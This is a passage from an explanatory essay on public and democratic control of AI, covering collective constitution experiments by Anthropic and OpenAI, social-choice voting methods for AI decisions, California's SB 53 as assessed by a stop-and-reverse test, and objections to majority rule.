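Elections are a crude way to influence how a model behaves, so two companies have asked people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used a website where they could propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed some proposals, merged similar ones and kept those with support across different groups of participants.

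Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version placed more weight on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in a standard test than the other model and did about as well on language and mathematics. This is decent evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but this was a small research model. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's product, although in 2024 the company added one principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution.

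For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests, without reading the Model Spec itself. A separate model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

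The 80 percent figure probably overstates public support for the Model Spec. The model that applied the rules had already been trained on people's preferences, so its judgments may have matched those of participants for reasons unrelated to the document. The company also chose the requests.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set some aside. Reviewers considered dangers that nobody could see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation under a permissive rule. That concern is reasonable, but participants never had a chance to discuss it. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It was also less willing to change the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec.

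| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | OpenAI's survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Proposed rules and voted on them | Ranked a chatbot's answers |
| What changed | A research model; later one principle for Claude | Parts of the Model Spec |
| Who had the final say | Anthropic | OpenAI |

These exercises gave the companies useful information about what people want, but the public gained no control because participants could not insist on a change or check later whether the models followed it.

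### Using voting theory to share decisions

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a more systematic approach based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They argue that the people affected by a model could share in many of the decisions involved in training it. These people could vote on whether to build the system, which kinds of data to use, what counts as good performance, which values to train into it, and whether it is ready for release.

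Different decisions require different voting methods. Suppose five groups are setting the highest acceptable error rate for software that filters job applications, and they propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percent. The average is 6.2 percent and the median, the middle value, is 3 percent. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 50 percent, the average rises to 12.2 percent but the median stays at 3 percent. Using the median therefore gives groups much less reason to exaggerate.

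Choosing a constitution is like electing a committee. Suppose 100 people must pick ten principles, and 60 of them support one list of ten while the other 40 support a completely different list. If the ten most popular principles win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional method would give the majority six and the minority four. This is fairer, but it might produce a worse constitution if the principles contradict each other.

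Bachmann and colleagues also suggest ways to test whether a finished system responds to people. They treat it as a function that takes a request X and the stated preferences of n groups and produces an answer:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

One test, called "participation", requires that no group ends up worse off because it stated its preferences. Suppose a chatbot helps school leavers choose a degree, and a parents' association asks it to mention scholarships. Researchers could ask the chatbot 1,000 questions, each with and without this request. If the parents preferred the answer without the request 100 times, the chatbot would fail the test 10 percent of the time.

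A chatbot that ignored everybody would pass this test perfectly, since its answers would be the same either way. A "unanimity" test is better at detecting such a chatbot, because it forbids giving an answer when every group prefers another available one. An auditor would need both tests, and probably several others.

The framework is useful because it replaces a vague demand for participation with specific decisions and measurable failures. But nobody has tried it on a real system, and it does not settle who counts as affected or how much weight each group deserves. It also leaves the developer, who "ultimately decide[s]" what the system does, outside the voting. As with a survey, a company could therefore hold a mathematically sound vote and then ignore the result.

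### Who can say no under California's law?

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a simple test of whether an arrangement provides real control. Somebody must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what has happened, and must answer for failing to act. They want this to be an identifiable person because committees tend to leave no one responsible. SB 53 is a good law to test this way because its text is precise and it is already in force.

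| Ability | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Incident reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use, protection for whistleblowers | Coverage of incidents like the Medicare breach |
| Challenge | The Attorney General can sue over false statements or a broken framework | A chance to object before the company acts |
| Stop | Nothing | Power to halt training, a release or an AI agent |
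| Reverse | Nothing | Power to order a recall or repairs |

SB 53 does fairly well on detection, partly allows a challenge and provides no way to stop or reverse anything. California's Attorney General is an identifiable person whom voters can replace. Companies must describe their internal governance but do not have to name anyone.

The legislature's stated aim for SB 53 was more transparency, and a state that knows more can pass a stronger law later. But SB 53 does not give the state the power to stop dangerous AI. Europe's law is stronger as written, since the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reply that such a power is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

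Having a power doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. The paper mentions Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper also lists fifty older arrangements, from referees to quarantine, as models for AI. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such arrangements succeed. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more review. The paper's test is still good because anyone can apply it to a law or a company by reading the documents.

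The power to reverse a decision may also give less control than it seems to. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) gives the example of Kentucky, which withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting fraud. By then social workers had lost skills, and the automation of their work continued.

### Objections to democratic control

Many people doubt that the public knows enough to control AI. OpenAI's survey partly supports this doubt, because participants judged single answers and could not see a rule's wider effects. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the public does not have to guide every technical decision. Citizens can decide whether a child protection agency should use AI at all without understanding how to train a model. For harder questions, a citizens' assembly can bring ordinary people together to study an issue and hear from experts before making recommendations.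 The assembly needs experts who disagree with one another, or whoever picks them could steer the result. This reply is convincing for questions about purposes and acceptable risks, but less so for questions such as whether a particular safeguard works, where most citizens would have to trust someone else's judgement.

Democracies are also slow. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, cite research showing that regulators mostly concentrate on the later stages of an AI system's life, after developers have made design choices that are hard to undo. Europe's experience so far fits this pattern. The best response is for the public to decide in advance what will trigger a stop, as stock exchanges do with trading halts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and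 a rule stating which checks must be complete before the next step. They concede that companies would try to manipulate both numbers, so an outsider should eventually keep the records. Setting rules in advance can make up for slow lawmaking, but only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

National laws have limited reach, too. The Medicare breach affected Australians, who cannot vote for the legislators of California, where OpenAI is based. Bogiatzis-Gibbons considers it very unlikely that countries will give foreigners a vote, and sees states as the main bodies able to enforce rules. A large market can extend a country's reach, because a company that wants European customers has to answer the Commission's questions wherever it is based. This does not work for a developer that does not want to sell there, or for a model that anyone can download.

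International agreements could fill some of this gap. Amodei thinks ambitious ones are unlikely, partly because democracies want to stay ahead of China. But distrustful rivals have sometimes accepted inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, so this example doesn't show that inspections of AI would work.

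The most basic objection is that a majority can be wrong. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that voting can magnify both knowledge and error. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. With a 45 percent chance each, the majority is just as likely to be wrong. Real voters are not independent, since they read the same news and may increasingly ask the same few AI models for advice, so even a well-informed public could make a shared mistake. The Dutch parliament's hard line on benefit fraud had wide support but harmed thousands of innocent families.

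Majorities can make mistakes, but so can companies and experts, which is a reason to limit majorities more than to exclude them. Entrenched rights can protect minorities, and regular elections let a later majority correct an earlier one, but elections offer weaker protection for AI than for most subjects. Dutch voters could change the benefit rules and pay compensation, but a majority that allowed the release of a dangerous model's weights for download could not get them back.
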